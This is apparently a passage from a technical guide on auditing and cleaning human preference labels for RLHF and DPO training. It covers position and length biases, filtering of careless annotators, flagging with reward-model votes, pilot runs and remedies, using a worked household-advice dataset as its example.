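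The bias toward the first answer is certainly a fault in the labels, because the order was random. If a share $s$ of labels goes to the first answer regardless of content, the first answer wins $\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{2}$ of the time. A win rate of 56% therefore gives $s = 12\%$, and about half of those labels will be wrong.

Length is harder to interpret, since a longer answer may be more useful. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of labels in WebGPT's question-answering data, 59.6% in a set based on StackExchange votes, and 63.1% in a synthetic dialogue set. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes an extreme case, where the answer designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers regenerated answers to reverse which was longer and asked the same annotators again, but this didn't separate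 length from quality, because a new answer can differ in both.

In the reviewed pairs where one answer was better, the reviewers preferred the longer answer 55% of the time. If the annotators' errors were unrelated to length, about 45 of the 100 wrong labels should favour the longer answer, give or take 10. In fact 65 do, so the annotators overrated length.

A shortcut is worth checking for even if it only weakly predicts which answer is preferred. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that answers with jargon beat answers without it only 54.4% of the time in the Skywork training data, but that preference models often rely on features like jargon more than people do.

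Removing pairs until length no longer predicts the label is risky. When Singhal and colleagues tried it, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT and from 70% to 61.9% on StackExchange. The StackExchange policy trained using the balanced data wrote shorter answers and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy, but the balanced policy for the synthetic dialogues won only 44%.

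A developer can only test for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for others automatically. They turn both answers in a pair into vectors, subtract one from the other, and train a small network to describe the difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model names each feature, and a regression estimates its effect on the label, controlling for answer length. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. Relabelling the harmful examples raised a reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its overall performance. The method is poor at detecting factual errors because the vectors are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions.

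### Finding careless annotators

A difference between the two source models can reveal who isn't reading. In Cai and Li (2025), *Users as Annotators*, each user has an attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If careful people prefer the larger model's answer in a share $\mu$ of pairs, the user picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big).$$

A user who chooses at random has attentiveness $\eta=0$ and picks each model half the time. The method alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. It does not use the text of the answers.

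Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on the rest. With prompts from UltraFeedback, dropping these users raised the win rate against the starting model from 63% to 67% for one mixture of users and from 58% to 64% for another. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the gains were 6 points and 1 point. The best share of users to drop depended on how many were careless, and the experiments included no real users.

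In the household dataset, reviewers preferred the larger model's answer in 80% of the pairs where one answer was better. Twelve of the 38 annotators picked that model's answer only 45–55% of the time, while the others averaged about 68%. Five of the twelve almost always clicked the first answer, which accounts for the position effect. The twelve also made more errors in the reviewed sample, where 53 of their 126 labels were wrong (42%), compared with 47 of the other annotators' 274 (17%).

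The developer sets aside the twelve annotators' remaining labels but keeps the answers, because somebody else can label them. This leaves about 6,230 labelled pairs and removes most of the scattered errors. However, the check doesn't catch attentive annotators who share a bias, and 41 of the 47 errors by the other annotators favour the longer answer.

The check needs only the existing labels, the source of each answer and an estimate of $\mu$. It fails if both answers come from the same model, because $\mu$ is then one half and careless annotators can't be distinguished from careful ones. In Cai and Li's test of that case, filtering left the win rate at 59%, although removing the annotators who were actually careless would have raised it to 67%. The check can also wrongly flag annotators with unusual tastes as careless, such as one who sincerely prefers the smaller model's plainer answers.

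### Topics and votes

Food storage and cooking account for 4,200 of the 9,500 household pairs, and gas and electrical safety for only 300. A random sample of 400 contains about 13 safety pairs, too few to estimate their error rate, so the developer reviews 100 more safety pairs and finds 40 of them wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* avoids this problem by sampling its 256 trusted summary pairs within categories from the start.

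Filtering can change the mix of topics, so topics are worth recounting after every filter. When Djuhera and colleagues filtered five datasets by prompt quality and reward score, information-seeking prompts made up 28.5% of the result, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, and reasoning fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. In the household dataset, removing the careless annotators' labels leaves fewer than 200 safety pairs with usable labels.

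A language model can sort prompts by topic at little cost, but the topic counts don't show whether the two answers to each prompt differ in a useful way. If neither answer to any gas question mentions ventilation, the policy can't learn to mention it from the labels. Movva and colleagues' features can reveal such gaps before anyone pays for labels.

Another check is to count the votes per pair. In the household dataset, 7,600 pairs have one vote, and 1,900 have two further votes from other annotators. The three votes disagree on 1,100 of these. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests dropping pairs with less than 70% agreement. This removes every two-to-one split among pairs with three votes, but it never removes a pair with one vote, because a single vote always gives 100% agreement. The rule would therefore discard many close calls and keep every label that no second annotator checked.

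### Reward models and disputed pairs

Next, the developer scores the 6,230 pairs with five reward models that have different base models and training data, and flags a pair if at least four of them prefer the rejected answer. On the 274 reviewed pairs from the same annotators, the rule flags 24 of the 47 wrong labels, 15 of the 186 correct ones, and 16 of the 41 pairs with no better answer.

Applying this check to the full set would flag about 1,250 pairs. Fewer than half of the flagged labels are wrong, so removing these pairs is safer than flipping their labels. Removal would leave about 5,000 pairs and lower the share of wrong labels from 17% to about 10%. These estimates are rough because the catch rate is based on 47 known errors and could be anywhere between 37% and 65%.

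Scoring the pairs with reward models probably takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and reading 100 flagged pairs takes a person about a day. Reading them shows why the models' scores disagree with the labels, which a vote among the models can't show. The reader should also check some unflagged pairs, because reward models often overrate long responses too and won't flag labels with the same bias.

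The Alignment Data Map, which appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, automates a similar comparison. In its main version, GPT-4o answers each prompt, and every candidate answer receives a score $s_i$ for how similar its meaning is to GPT-4o's answer. The tool then compares these scores with the dataset's own ratings $y_i$:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

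A low value suggests a doubtful label. For example, one UltraFeedback prompt asked for only a singer's name. GPT-4 rated the correct name alone 2.75 and a wrong name followed by an unrelated quiz question 3.25. The tool scored the correct response 1.0 and the wrong one 0.22.

The formula is much less sensitive to ordinary reversals. If two answers have ratings of 5 and 4 but scores of 0.8 and 0.9, $S$ is 0.986, compared with 0.999 when the scores are swapped to match the order of the ratings.

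Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the 1% of their UltraFeedback data with the lowest values. Llama-3-8B won 27.8% of its MT-Bench comparisons with GPT-3.5 before preference training. DPO on the original labels lowered this to 25.6%, and DPO on labels based on the tool's scores raised it to 28.8%. With SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, the win rate was 30.9% on the original labels and 28.1% on the score-based ones. The scores matched human judgments on about 68% of 5,200 comparisons, so they are better suited to choosing pairs to read than to replacing labels. Scoring 9,500 prompts would cost around $50, at about half a cent per prompt.

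The tool also selects training data by keeping prompts whose answers all score high. Training Llama on this third of UltraFeedback with SimPO gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 25.2%, compared with 17.5% for the full data. With DPO, the subset gave 17.7% and the full data 18.2%. The paper labels a check with three random seeds as SimPO, but the scores match its DPO runs, so the SimPO gain seems to come from single runs. Preferring pairs of similar quality also conflicts with the experiments on answers from larger and smaller models, where a wider gap helped.

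### Small training runs

Pilot runs test whether the labels left after cleaning improve a model. The developer trains a small model separately on a quarter, half and all of the cleaned pairs. A judge then compares each trained model's answers to 1,000 new prompts with the starting model's answers. The developer also does three more runs for comparison. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

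| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1,250 cleaned pairs | 54% |
| 2,500 cleaned pairs | 58% |
| 5,000 cleaned pairs | 61% |
| 9,100 pairs before cleaning by annotator and vote | 56% |
| 5,000 cleaned pairs with shuffled labels | 51% |
| 5,000 cleaned pairs with the longer answer marked as better | 57% |

The learning curve is still rising between a quarter of the data and all of it, so more good labels would probably help, though the gain from the last step alone is within the margin of error. Training on a smaller set also means fewer updates in one pass, which could explain some of the difference. The developer should therefore repeat the quarter-size run with as many updates as the full run before concluding that data is the limit.

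Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed an early version of this test for reward models. They advised dataset publishers to report how much better a model performs when trained on the full set than on 10–25% of it. Of four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF showed the largest gains from added data, with each doubling raising held-out accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%. On RewardBench, more data often didn't help, and 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF could outperform 140,000 of Anthropic's. Shen and colleagues also compared training on pairs with dissimilar answers to training on the same number of randomly selected pairs. The dissimilar pairs often helped a 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion or more parameters.

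The shuffled-label control trains on the same pairs, but with the chosen answer in each pair picked at random. If the resulting model still clearly beats the starting model, the gain comes from something other than the preferences, such as the judge's biases or the format of the answers. Here the control's win rate is near 50%, so the labels matter. The control's training accuracy is also useful, because DPO has memorised random labels in a published test. If that accuracy is high here, high training accuracy on the real labels proves little.

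Shuffling destroys shortcuts along with real preferences, so it can't distinguish between them. The last run in the table addresses this and achieves more than half of the cleaned data's gain. Using PPO, Singhal and colleagues found an even closer match between rewarding length alone and using a learned reward model. On WebGPT, length alone won 56% of comparisons with the starting model, and the learned reward model won 58%. On the synthetic dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. Their judge may also have favoured longer responses, and so may the developer's.

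Six pilot runs on a model with one to three billion parameters might take a day of computing, but they can miss problems that appear only in a larger model or a longer run.

### Warning signs during a pilot

If training accuracy rises, for example from 70% to 90%, while accuracy on the 340 clean test pairs stays at 66%, the model is memorising labels. The developer should stop earlier or look for more errors. The test labels must come from the reviewers, because a policy that learns the annotators' bias will appear to improve on labels with the same bias.

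A reward model can also stay fairly accurate when its training labels are noisy. With 30% of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues' reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. On UltraFeedback, the flips reduced the model's overconfidence, so the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results shrank from 0.183 to 0.086. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that the labels are clean.

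Margins may grow during training without the model's answers getting better. In Lee, Kim and colleagues' SimPO runs, training on the prompts whose answers varied most in quality gave high accuracy and large margins from the start, but the resulting models usually wrote worse answers than models trained on consistently good answers. The only way to notice this is to generate answers at several checkpoints and have someone compare them. The first checkpoint should come before a quarter of the pass through the data, since overoptimization can begin that early.

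Some decline in the chosen answers' probability is normal in DPO, but it becomes a concern if the win rate also falls or the model starts writing things that neither answer contained. The developer should then read the new outputs and look for pairs whose answers are too similar, since likelihood displacement usually happens with such pairs.

### Choosing a remedy

Few published thresholds for these decisions come from experiments. As a rule of thumb for a dataset with 15% noise, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the rDPO loss if the noise rate is known, IPO if it isn't, and relabelling the pairs a model is least certain about. But rDPO assumes that errors are scattered, which is no longer true of the household dataset, and IPO did worse than DPO in the film-review test with 40% of labels flipped.

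| What the checks show | Remedy | In the household dataset | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on usable answers, in a small or important group | Relabel | The 300 safety pairs first, then the 2,870 pairs from careless annotators, with instructions about length | Benefit measured on Chatbot Arena's refusals; the size of the group is a rule of thumb |
| Two bad answers, or most reward models contradict the label | Remove | About 1,250 pairs | Removal beat flipping in 16 of 20 measured comparisons; four votes out of five is a rule of thumb |
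| Careful people disagree | Soften the label | Train two-to-one splits towards a probability of two thirds | The finite margin follows from the DPO loss; the 70% agreement cut-off is a rule of thumb |
| The learning curve is rising, or a topic has few pairs | Collect more | New safety questions, with answers that differ in their warnings | Rule of thumb |
| Errors are scattered and affect no more than about 30% of labels | Train a separate reward model | Not yet, because the remaining errors favour length | Measured in one small experiment, where iterative DPO led at 30% flips and collapsed at 45% |
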